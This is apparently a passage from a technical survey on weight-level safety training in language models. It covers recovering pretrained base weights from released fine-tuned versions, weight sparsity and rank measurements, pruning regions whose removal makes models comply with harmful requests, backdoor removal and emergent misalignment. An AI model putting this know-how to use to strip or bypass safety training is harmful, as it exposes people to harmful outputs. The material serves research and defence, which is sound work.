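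The value for preference training is only about 0.02, even though any two of those models shared about 80 per cent of their training data. The random start of LoRA training may explain this. Training usually begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so a light update is close to the gradient (the direction in which training would change the full matrix) restricted to r random input directions. Two independent sets of 64 directions out of 4,096 overlap by 64/4,096 on average, which gives a cosine of about 0.016 even if the data are identical. The close match with 0.02 may be partly luck, but it suggests that training versions separately on the same safety data does not create a common S. A common S requires the same change to the weights, and training on similar data from different random starts can produce nearly perpendicular changes.

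But a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared row space. Two updates B₁A and B₂A can be at right angles as matrices and still respond to the same inputs. The ranks of the differences between models are a better test, which the benchmark's updates passed, as the previous section noted. The sample is narrow, though. Hugging Face attributes all fifteen Stable Diffusion adapters in the main set to one Civitai user, and the researchers trained the Mistral and vision models themselves.

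Other fine-tuned models may overlap much more. He and colleagues cite experimental evidence that adapters for different tasks can share their input-side factor A, and several methods for training LoRA across organisations deliberately fix or share one factor. Reusing a random seed could accidentally have a similar effect if every version starts from the same A and light training barely changes it.

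If the updates share only part of their row spaces, the ambiguity described earlier for identical row spaces is smaller but remains. With 4,096 rows and five shared directions, at least 20,480 numbers in the base stay undetermined, about 0.1 per cent of the matrix. Someone who knew the five directions could project them out of every model and, if what remained of the updates was diverse, use the three-model theorem to recover the base's response to all other inputs. But the undetermined numbers could still matter a great deal for behaviour if safety training acted mainly on those five directions.

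### What the order of training protects

If a developer keeps the pretrained weights secret, the order of training determines what an outsider can recover from the published versions. The table assumes at least three versions with diverse low-rank updates after the branch point.

| Order of training | What the published versions determine |
|---|---|
| Safety training once, then separate fine-tuning of each version | The safety-trained model, W + S |
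| Separate safety training of each version | The pretrained model, W |
| Shared safety training, then further safety training of each version | W + S, without the later safety training |

The third arrangement may be the most practical. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a developer has reason to repeat some safety training after specialising each version. An outsider might undo the repeated training, but the resulting model would still have the shared safety training.

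The shared change can also come after the others. A developer could train a safety adapter once and add exactly the same matrix S to existing versions. Since addition works in any order, the weights are again (W + S) + N_i, and the lowest-rank base includes S. This does not show whether an adapter trained on one model produces safe behaviour in another.

A developer who trains each version's safety separately may not notice at once that the releases can expose the base. Two releases leave the base undetermined, as shown earlier, but a third can determine it. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a developer can't retract a public model after discovering this weakness. They suggest changing the training so that recovery would need an infeasible number of models. Freezing the same random factor A in every version would achieve this in principle, since updates with a common row space never determine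 the base. But an outsider could still average the released weights, which gives W plus the average of the updates. If the updates largely cancelled in the average, the resulting model might behave much like the pretrained one, so keeping the base weights undetermined would not guarantee that safe behaviour survives.

Publishing the pretrained weights W removes any such protection. Anyone can then subtract W from a version to get S + N_i. If three or more diverse versions are also public, the recovery method gives W + S, and subtracting W leaves S. This S is the total change from all the training the versions share, so for an ordinary assistant it also includes the changes that taught the model to hold a dialogue and follow instructions.

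## Whether real safety updates are low-rank or sparse

Recovering a base model from its fine-tuned versions requires updates that have low rank or leave most weights unchanged. LoRA guarantees low rank, but developers often train every weight, and then the update must be measured to find out whether it is low-rank or sparse. Most of the models measured so far were trained for mathematics, reasoning or general instruction following, so the results apply to safety training only as far as it uses similar methods and data.

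### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. In the main comparison, reinforcement learning and preference training left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, although every weight was free to change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

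The training data seem to affect sparsity more than the training method does. Updates were sparse when the model learned from text similar to what it would have written itself, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged. DPO left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the model had not first been trained on similar data. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8 per cent unchanged with it, 68.8 without). Safety training that imitates refusals written by people or another model is therefore likely to change most weights, while preference training after that stage may change far fewer.

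Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, freezing from the start the weights that had not changed in the original runs. The new models scored as well as the originals or better, and every weight matched to within 0.0001. But that tolerance is loose. Horwitz and colleagues found that preference training moved a typical Mistral weight by only 0.00001, so even a copy of the starting model with no further training might have matched at most positions.

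### What counts as an unchanged weight

In the main comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵ (0.00001). All the checkpoints were in bfloat16, where larger numbers have larger gaps between possible values. For weights of about 0.002 or more in size, the gap is at least 0.000015, so any stored change exceeds the tolerance. For smaller weights, the gap is below the tolerance, so the comparison misses some real changes. The tolerance can therefore only overstate the share of unchanged weights.

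Mukherjee and colleagues also report results for a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which nearly requires identical values. In the table, KTO and ORPO are preference-training methods, and PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Training | Unchanged within 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
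| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The tolerance accounts for nearly 30 percentage points in some models and almost nothing in others. The last model, which was not in the main comparison, also falls below the range found there. Even so, at least half the weights stayed the same in every model under the stricter test.

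In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one, which for bfloat16 is equivalent to testing for exact equality. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19 per cent unchanged. They also object that a fixed tolerance can report false changes, since 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 10⁻⁵ but round to the same stored value. This can't affect a comparison of two bfloat16 files, because neither file can contain those numbers.

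Rounding to bfloat16 also hides changes that are too small to reach the next value the format can store. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each change larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite earlier work in which it mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage. Reinforcement learning may therefore act on nearly all the weights but move most of them too little to change their stored values. This kind of sparsity is still useful for recovering a base model from published files, because recovery depends on the stored values.

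### A report that nearly every weight changed

The sparsity results seem to conflict with *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports that about 98 per cent of the weights changed in three versions of Qwen3-14B, two made by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained all three from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Zhu and colleagues examined two of the three models and found that reinforcement learning had changed 32 per cent of the weights and supervised fine-tuning 81 per cent.

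A stricter tolerance can't explain the conflict, because Zhu and colleagues already counted every difference between bfloat16 values. Comparing the weights at 32-bit precision might reveal more changes from reinforcement learning, but it would not make them as large as the changes from supervised fine-tuning. Yet Bai and colleagues report total sizes for the three updates that differ by less than 1.5 per cent. They also report that exactly 55.23 per cent of the normalisation weights changed in each version.

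A more likely explanation is that Bai and colleagues subtracted the wrong starting checkpoint. Qwen3-14B-Base has a post-trained counterpart called Qwen3-14B. Subtracting that model instead would add the difference between the two Qwen checkpoints to each update. If that difference was much larger than the updates, all three would look almost the same.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, provide a way to check this idea. They list Qwen3-14B as the starting point for two of the same models, whereas Huan and colleagues list a different one. The update from reinforcement learning was 8.25 per cent as large as the starting weights, and the update from supervised fine-tuning was 8.4 per cent as large. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.98 in the part that was compared. Qi, Tang and Zhu attribute this to matched training data and computation.

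Most other models in their study that went straight from a base to reinforcement learning moved by only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The one exception is another Qwen model, for which they and Zhu and colleagues also list different starting points. If the supposed reinforcement learning update is almost entirely the gap between the two Qwen checkpoints, and the other update is the same gap plus a real update at right angles to it, their cosine similarity should be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98, which is the reported value. This explanation is an inference from published figures, and repeating the subtraction with Qwen3-14B-Base would settle it. Until someone does that, the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence against sparse updates.

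### Why a sparse update can have full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates in four models after preference training or reinforcement learning. On average, it was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. A sparse update can have such a high rank because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs only 4,096 non-zero entries, or 0.02 per cent of the total, to reach full rank. An update that changes 5 per cent of the entries has about 200 times as many.

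But a rank this high doesn't show that the update is spread evenly over thousands of directions. Rounding alone can make a low-rank update full-rank by adding small errors in many positions. The measured rank also depends on the threshold below which a singular value is treated as zero. Qi and colleagues found that one trained weight matrix seemed to gain 1,439 in rank with the threshold at the limit of numerical precision, but no matrix gained more than 87 with a coarser threshold.

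### What the singular values show

Several studies have looked at where updates lie relative to the singular value decomposition of the base model's weights. Zhu and colleagues sum the leading singular components of a base weight matrix and call the positions with the largest entries its principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small-magnitude weights more often. The second result is partly due to rounding, because a small weight needs a smaller change to reach the next stored value. In Llama 3 models trained with DPO or a related preference method, updates also tended to fall outside the principal weights, and the leading singular directions of the matrices hardly moved.

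These results describe the base model's directions but don't establish how many directions the update has. An update that avoids the base's leading directions can have rank 1 or rank 4,000.

Zhu and colleagues also rearranged the internal coordinates of two layers before training, without changing what the network computed. Separate training runs normally changed many of the same weights. This overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rearranged layers but remained in the others. The positions of the changed weights therefore depend on the base model's coordinates.

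Qi and colleagues compared each matrix's singular values before and after 29 training stages in eight model families. The average cosine similarity between the two lists of values was at least 0.9999. Small updates guarantee a high similarity, because the squared changes in the singular values can't add up to more than the squared size of the update. The largest update from preference training or reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning was 0.7 per cent of the weights' size, which is small enough to keep the cosine above 0.9999. The largest supervised update was 29 per cent, which would have allowed a cosine as low as 0.957, so its size alone doesn't explain why the singular values barely changed.

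Someone who has only the trained model can therefore learn almost nothing from its singular values about what training changed. Qi and colleagues also removed the part of each update that rescales the base's singular values. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved mathematics scores by at least a point, the average score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception, a small model trained on the output of a very large one, lost 20.3 points.

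LoRA updates have a fixed maximum rank, but training can distribute their size unevenly among the available directions. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with rank-16 updates to eight models learning mathematics. Reinforcement learning concentrated the updates in fewer directions at every learning rate tested, while supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates spread them out. At low learning rates, reinforcement learning also changed the directions faster.

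They changed one part of training at a time to find the cause. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Both differences appeared once they added this subtraction, even when the model was learning from a fixed set of answers. They did not study safety training, but if the same differences appear there, the smallest components of a LoRA update may be hard to distinguish from rounding errors, and an outsider could underestimate the update's rank.

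### How many directions matter

A worked example shows how an update can have full rank and still be concentrated. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 update has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.1. Its squared size is

10² + 4,095 × 0.1² = 100 + 40.95 = 140.95,

so one direction accounts for 71 per cent. Different measures of rank give very different answers for this update.

| Measure | Result |
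|---|---|
| Algebraic rank (number of non-zero singular values) | 4,096 |
| Directions needed for 90 per cent of the squared size | 2,687 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 20 |
| Stable rank | 1.4 |
| Directions needed for 70 per cent of the squared size | 1 |

The stable rank is the squared size divided by the square of the largest singular value, here 140.95/100. The entropy-based measure, which Liu and colleagues use, first computes the share pᵢ of the squared size in each direction. It is then

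exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which equals k when k directions have equal shares.

Qi and colleagues report average stable ranks of 11 to 382 for updates from supervised fine-tuning, and 11 to 89 for later reinforcement learning or preference training. The stable rank limits how good a low-rank approximation can be. An update's largest direction holds a share of its squared size equal to 1 divided by the stable rank, so k directions together hold at most k divided by the stable rank. The supervised update to Xiaomi's MiMo-7B has a stable rank of 382, so its 64 leading directions hold at most about 17 per cent of its squared size, and a rank-64 approximation would miss most of the update. The DPO update to OLMo 2 has a stable rank of 20, so 64 directions might hold nearly all of it, but the stable rank alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

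Another way to measure effective rank is to add only the k leading pieces of each matrix's update to the base model and find the smallest k that makes it as safe as the fully trained model. In *LoX* (2025), six pieces per matrix were enough to restore the measured safety of a preference-trained LLaMA-2-7B, judged by how often it complied with harmful requests. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, six pieces have 49,116 free numbers, which is 0.3 per cent of the number of entries.

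This result is consistent with an algebraic rank above 99 per cent, because the remaining directions may have little effect on the chosen test. Those directions could still matter for other requests or abilities, and the six leading directions may do more than produce refusals (see the next section).

The result also depends on which update one decomposes. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 7.3 per cent, and the DPO stage that followed changed them by only 0.2 per cent. The squared size of the DPO update is therefore less than 0.1 per cent of that of the supervised update. If refusals came mainly from the DPO stage, the leading directions of the total update could omit almost all of the change that produced them.

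### Which conditions each kind of training meets

The table compares the measurements with the two assumptions that allow an outsider to recover a base from several models.

| Training | Low rank | Most weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Holds by design, apart from rounding | Usually fails |
| Full supervised fine-tuning on text from people or other models | Fails, and is a poor approximation after heavy training | Fails |
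| Full preference training or reinforcement learning on text close to the model's own | Fails exactly, but may hold approximately | Holds in many models, for up to about 92 per cent of the weights |
| Full preference training on unfamiliar text | Probably fails exactly, but may hold approximately | Fails |

Both assumptions also require diversity, which for sparse updates means different models change different weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random seed. Each run changed 36.7 per cent of the weights, and about 60 per cent of those changed in one run were also changed in the other. If the positions had been independent, the overlap would have been 36.7 per cent.

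This overlap could limit how many of the base weights can be recovered. If some weights change in every run and the rest change independently, all with the same probability, the measured figures imply that 18 per cent of the weights always change and that each of the others has a 23 per cent chance of changing. With three models, at least two would then agree on the base value for 71 per cent of the weights, and adding more models could never raise that share above 82 per cent. If all changes were independent, ten models would be enough to raise it above 99 per cent.

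Runs trained on different data still overlap in which weights they change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows and columns, which violates the assumption in Candès and colleagues' theorem that changes fall at random positions.

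If the base is public, the update is known, and one can try to split it into a low-rank part and a sparse part. When most entries of the update are exactly zero, the whole update must be the sparse part. The theorems require the low-rank part to be spread out, so it would change nearly every entry, and a sparse part could not cancel all those changes. For dense supervised updates, the ranks and stable ranks alone are not enough to determine whether such a split exists.

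### What a full-rank tail does to the recovered base

Suppose every update consists of a few leading pieces L_i and a tail T_i of many small ones, so that

X_i = W + L_i + T_i.

Even if an outsider identified every L_i perfectly, subtracting them and averaging the results would give W plus the average of the tails. If the n tails are equally large and at right angles to each other, their average is smaller than a single tail by a factor of √n, as with whole updates.

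In the worked example, the tail has size √40.95, or 6.4, and the whole update has size 11.9. With five such models, plain averaging leaves an error of 5.3. Removing the leading pieces lowers it to 2.9, which still leaves 29 per cent of the squared error. On the logarithmic scale of Horwitz and colleagues, this is an improvement of about 0.5. Their method improved on averaging by more than 10 for the vision transformer, whose updates had low rank by design. The theorems on stable recovery don't help here, because they only limit the error to a multiple of the tail's size.

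Adding models reduces the error slowly, since making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many models. Any part of the tail that all the models share doesn't shrink and ends up in the recovered base, just as shared safety training does.

An inaccurate reconstruction of the base model could still behave much like the original. If a few leading directions of the safety update account for the measured safety, as in the LLaMA-2-7B model in *LoX*, removing them might restore the pretrained model's answers to harmful requests, even though the remaining directions would leave most individual weights slightly wrong.

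## Whether the safety part of an update can be isolated from the rest

When the base and trained models are both public, subtracting their weights gives the whole update, ΔW, but doesn't identify which part produces safe behaviour. In *LoX*, the six leading pieces of the update to each matrix restored a LLaMA-2 model's measured safety. This shows that those pieces are enough to produce safe answers, but not that they are the safety part of the update.

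### Enough, needed and specific

Claims about a set of weight directions and safety come in three kinds:

- The directions are **enough** for safety if adding only this part of the update to the base makes the model safe.
- They are **needed** if removing them from the trained model makes it unsafe.
- They are **specific** if changing them affects safety and little else.

A training update may have no part that is sufficient for safety, necessary for it and specific to it. Suppose training changes two numbers in a model, a and b, from 0 to 1. The model solves maths problems if a is at least 1, and refuses harmful requests if a + b is at least 2. Resetting b to 0 stops the refusals but leaves the maths ability intact, so the change to b is necessary for safety and specific to it. But it isn't sufficient, because a base model with only b changed doesn't refuse. Changing only a isn't sufficient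 either. Changing both is sufficient but not specific, because undoing both changes also removes the maths ability.

If the model instead refused whenever a or b was at least 1, either change alone would be enough, so neither would be necessary. An experiment that adds directions to a base model therefore can't replace one that removes them. Showing specificity also requires testing other abilities, and the result holds only for the abilities tested.

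### Why the split needs an outside contrast

Suppose someone proposes a split ΔW = M_safety + M_rest. For any matrix D of the same shape,

ΔW = (M_safety + D) + (M_rest − D)

is another split of the same update. Limits on rank or sparsity can narrow the choice but, as noted earlier, can't show which part is safety. That takes information from outside the update.

To isolate the safety part of an update, a developer can train the same base model twice on the same data, such as medical texts, once with safety examples mixed in and once without. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives a matrix. This matrix is the safety part only if the medical training changed the weights in the same way both times, so that those changes cancel. It can make other models safe too only if its effect on behaviour doesn't depend on what else a model has learned.

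A network with two layers and one weight in each shows how that can fail. Its output is uvx, where x is the input and both weights, u and v, start at 1. One update raises u to 2 and another raises v to 2. For x = 1, the outputs are:

| | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u = 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each update adds 1 to the output on its own, but together they add 3. The update to v adds 1 without the other update and 2 with it. The extra 1 comes from the interaction between the updates, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. The weight changes add exactly, and the network has no nonlinear step, but their effects on the output don't add because one layer multiplies the output of the other.

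### Weight disentanglement

The same problem arises in task arithmetic, the practice of adding and subtracting updates from separate fine-tuning runs to give a model new skills or remove old ones. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the condition under which it works weight disentanglement. Let τ₁, …, τ_T be the updates for T tasks, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, with no input in two sets. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for the base weights. The condition is

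f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) if x is in D_t,

and f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks. It has to hold for a whole range of coefficients α. Each update then affects only the inputs of its own task. Its effect on those inputs need not be proportional to α_t, so disentangled updates can still act nonlinearly.

The network uvx doesn't meet the condition because both updates change the output for the same x. But the rank-one update M from the first section adds nothing to a layer's output for the input (1, 0, −1). If another task gave the layer only multiples of that input, M wouldn't change the layer's output on that task.

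Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the condition on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured how often a model with two updates predicted differently from one with only the relevant update. Disagreement was rare near the pretrained weights but grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. In one model, subtracting a task's update lowered average accuracy on that task from 48.4 per cent before fine-tuning to 24.0 per cent, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 63.4 to 60.7. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so it arises in pretraining. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds that it can also come from how the updates are made.

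In language models, the effects of updates are often not additive. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interactions like the one in the table above in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One merged model showed an interaction of 6.9 percentage points on code prompts and none on maths prompts. For the same code prompts, the interaction fell to 0.3 points in the template used in training and rose to 12.5 in a chat template not used in training. A contrast measured in the usual prompt format may therefore not hold in another, which matters for safety because many attacks work by changing the format of a request.

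Safety also fits the formal definition of disentanglement poorly, because the definition covers only tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Harmful requests and maths questions are different inputs, so an update for refusals and one for maths could in principle be disentangled. But dialogue format, tone and instruction-following also affect the answers to harmful requests, so their inputs overlap with those of safety training.

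### Removing a small region of the weights

Much of the work on isolating safety builds on Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They similarly projected the directions important for ordinary instructions out of those important for refusals.

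The selected regions held about 3 per cent of the weights or 2.5 per cent of the ranks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90 per cent, but barely changed average accuracy on seven language tests. In these models, the regions were therefore needed for refusals and fairly specific to them. But they are parts of the trained weights, not of the update, so some may hardly have changed since pretraining.

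Freezing the weights needed for safety gave little protection against further fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a model can become unsafe even when those weights stay unchanged.

If safety had a definite location, different sets of harmful requests should also lead to the same one. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets and several methods for finding safety regions, including those of Wei and colleagues. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components that all ten regions shared by the number that appeared in at least one. In most settings, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. Removing components that also mattered for ordinary requests lowered it further, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.

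This is a strict measure, however. For ten regions of equal size, a score of 0.28 means that about 30 to 80 per cent of each region is common to all ten. The share is 80 per cent if every remaining component appears in only one region, and 30 per cent if every remaining component appears in nine. The results rule out a fixed set of safety weights that could be found with any dataset, but the regions could still share a sizeable common core.

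More recently, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for weights that help a model write harmful answers once something has bypassed its refusals. Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers while leaving most other abilities largely intact. Weights found with one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. Removing random weights of the same size did not have this effect, and the researchers could not separate factual knowledge in the same way, so the method doesn't simply isolate whatever one looks for.

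Orgad and colleagues state that their result shows the selected weights are necessary for harmful generation, not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and setting the rest to zero destroys the model. The effect was also not fully specific, since the altered models refused harmless questions about financial advice more often. Across the Olmo 3 checkpoints, harmful generation became easier to separate from other abilities as post-training went on, especially after preference training. This suggests that the separation comes partly from training, though the researchers note that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

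### Adding a safety correction or subtracting a backdoor

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning. They start with an aligned model, measure how fine-tuning on harmful answers changes its weights, and reverse the sign of that change to get a "safety vector". To reduce the changes in this vector that harm ordinary performance, they keep only the part that lies in the leading directions of each layer's output when the aligned model refuses harmful requests. They then add this part to a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning on another task.

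The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on two classification tasks. RESTA is an earlier method that adds a safety vector without the projection.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: harmful requests refused | Yahoo questions: accuracy | Yahoo questions: harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 86% | 4% | 63% | 4% |
| With RESTA | 69% | 51% | 25% | 33% |
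| With LSSF | 85% | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The projection clearly helped here. But in Qwen2.5-7B, RESTA did nearly as well as LSSF on the news task, so unwanted changes in the safety vector don't always do much damage.

The experiment shows that the projected correction is enough to restore refusals in a model that has already had safety training, but not that it would make a pretrained base safe, because the rest of the original alignment is still present in the tested model. Unchanged accuracy at sorting news articles is only weak evidence that the correction affects safety alone, since that task uses few of a language model's abilities. The evidence for a safety subspace has to come from the behaviour of the repaired models, because the projection places any vector in the chosen subspace, whatever the vector contains.

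The clearest success involves a behaviour that researchers planted themselves. A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker has chosen when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into CLIP image classifiers by adding triggers to 3 per cent of the training images. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on images with the trigger, used the resulting change in weights as an estimate of the backdoor's direction, and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's weights.

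This removed about 99 per cent of the backdoor's effect and kept 96 per cent of the accuracy on clean images. On one set of scene photographs, for instance, the attack's success rate fell from 91.4 to 1.25 per cent and accuracy fell from 74.4 to 70.7 per cent. Abdelraheem and colleagues also found little interaction between the backdoor part and the rest of the update. Backdoors fit the definition of weight disentanglement unusually well, because every image either has the trigger or doesn't. A harmful request has no such trigger, and a model has to understand the request before it can tell that it should refuse.

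### Leading directions that strengthen everything

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the leading directions of an update are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models. They took these directions from two kinds of update, one from a base model to its publicly released aligned version and one from a base model to a version they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. If the leading directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should depend on them more than training on maths does.

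The researchers kept only the part of each later update that lay in the leading directions, using between 1 and 99 per cent of the available directions. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same update or taken from a random matrix. The share of an update's squared size that remained was about the same for maths training, harmful training and both controls. But maths training improved accuracy more, and harmful training produced more harm, when the researchers kept the leading directions instead of random ones.

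Some of these differences were small. In Llama 3.2 1B, harmful training with three quarters of the directions gave a harm score of 3.66 on a five-point scale for the leading directions and about 3.55 for the controls. Useful and harmful learning responded in the same way, which is evidence against a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions.

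They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on a mixture of maths and 20 per cent harmful data and then removing the part of the update in the leading directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so a defence based on this projection would have no advantage over a random one.

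Another experiment compared the subspaces of different updates, using a measure that is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The measure ignores sign, so safety training and harmful training should overlap strongly if they move the weights in opposite ways along the same directions. In the aligned models, however, the largest overlap was between useful and harmful training. This could partly be because both updates started from the same aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base. But a shared starting point can't explain the result in the safety-tuned models, where the useful update overlapped most with the earlier safety update, even though the useful and harmful updates started from the same model. The results were similar in individual layers and in a model whose safety training used only DPO.

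### Safety corrections for different domains

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, used an outside contrast of the kind described above. For each of eight professional domains, they trained one LoRA adapter on the domain's texts and another on the same texts plus safety data. Across seven base models, models with the first kind of adapter gave harmful answers to 69.8 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4 per cent for models with the second. The researchers took the difference between the two adapters as the safety correction for that domain.

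Arazzi and colleagues compared these corrections in Qwen2.5-7B for every pair of domains and every matrix, 5,488 comparisons in all. The mean cosine similarity was 0.028, and none exceeded 0.30. The mean similarity between an adapter and its own safety-trained version was 0.207. They conclude that no single direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

However, the figure of 0.207 raises doubts about the contrast itself. Suppose that adding safety data left the domain part of the adapter unchanged and added a safety part at right angles to it. If the safety part were s times as large as the domain part, the cosine between the two adapters would be

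1/√(1 + s²).

A cosine of 0.207 would require s to be about 4.7, making the safety part nearly five times as large as everything the adapter had learned about its domain. More likely, the second training run learned the domain partly along different directions. If so, the domain part doesn't cancel, and the "safety correction" includes the difference between two ways of learning medicine or law.

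The domains can share a correction even when the cosine between their weight differences is low. If each difference is the sum of a common matrix C and an individual remainder, and the remainders are at right angles to C and to one another, the cosine between two differences equals C's share of their squared size. A cosine of 0.028 would mean that C makes up 2.8 per cent of the squared size, or about 17 per cent of the size. A part that small can still affect behaviour. One could test how much of the low cosine comes from the domains by comparing two corrections trained for the same domain from different random starts.

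There is some reason to expect safety updates to have a common element, because different weight changes can have a similar effect on a model's activations. Arazzi and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones, with a different correction for each. They then measured how far the correction shifted activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusals. The shift was 36.7 for harmful prompts and 6.1 for harmless questions in the adapter's domain.

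LSSF is consistent with these results. It repairs models that had safety training before fine-tuning weakened it, so its correction can move each of them back towards the same aligned model. Arazzi and colleagues attached their adapters to pretrained bases, which had no earlier aligned state to return to.

### A direction that was separable in geometry but not in behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which has nothing to do with the misaligned subspaces in an earlier section. Nadaf (2026) studied it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looking for activation directions that represent whether the speaker is reckless or careful.

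Nadaf's experiments test all three claims. Projecting the directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas projecting out random directions left it at 27.5 per cent, so the directions were needed for the behaviour to form. They were also enough to produce it, since adding them to the original model led to misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the projection also abolished the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which is evidence that the directions are not specific to broad misalignment. Projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients, rather than the activations, had almost no effect.

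In a separate test, Nadaf examined whether a model's general disposition to be misaligned could be separated from its ability to portray a bad character, which a harmless story might require. Nadaf extracted a direction for each and projected the second out of the first, which left a geometrically distinct direction for the disposition. If this direction were specific to the disposition, removing it from the weights should have reduced misalignment much more than the ability to portray bad characters. Instead, the ability fell somewhat more, though the standardised difference was −0.23 with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

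The test had limited statistical power and used a single model, so it doesn't prove that the two can't be separated. Nadaf also notes that all the weight edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and that this method may explain the result. The experiment does show that researchers still need to test behaviour even when two directions are at right angles.

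*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) gives another example, from a classifier that detects harmful images and text. Removing one internal direction ruined the classifier's handling of harmless inputs, even though that direction had a cosine of only 0.129 with their average representation, while removing another with a cosine of 0.870 did not.

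### Where the findings conflict and where they don't

Wei and colleagues could remove safety with little effect on other abilities, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions specific to safety. Both results are possible in the model with two numbers, where refusing requires a and b, and maths requires only a. Wei and colleagues first subtracted what is used for ordinary instructions, which leaves b. Removing b stops the refusals but not the maths. Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions of an update without subtracting anything, so their subspace can contain both a and b, in which case changing it affects maths as well as safety.

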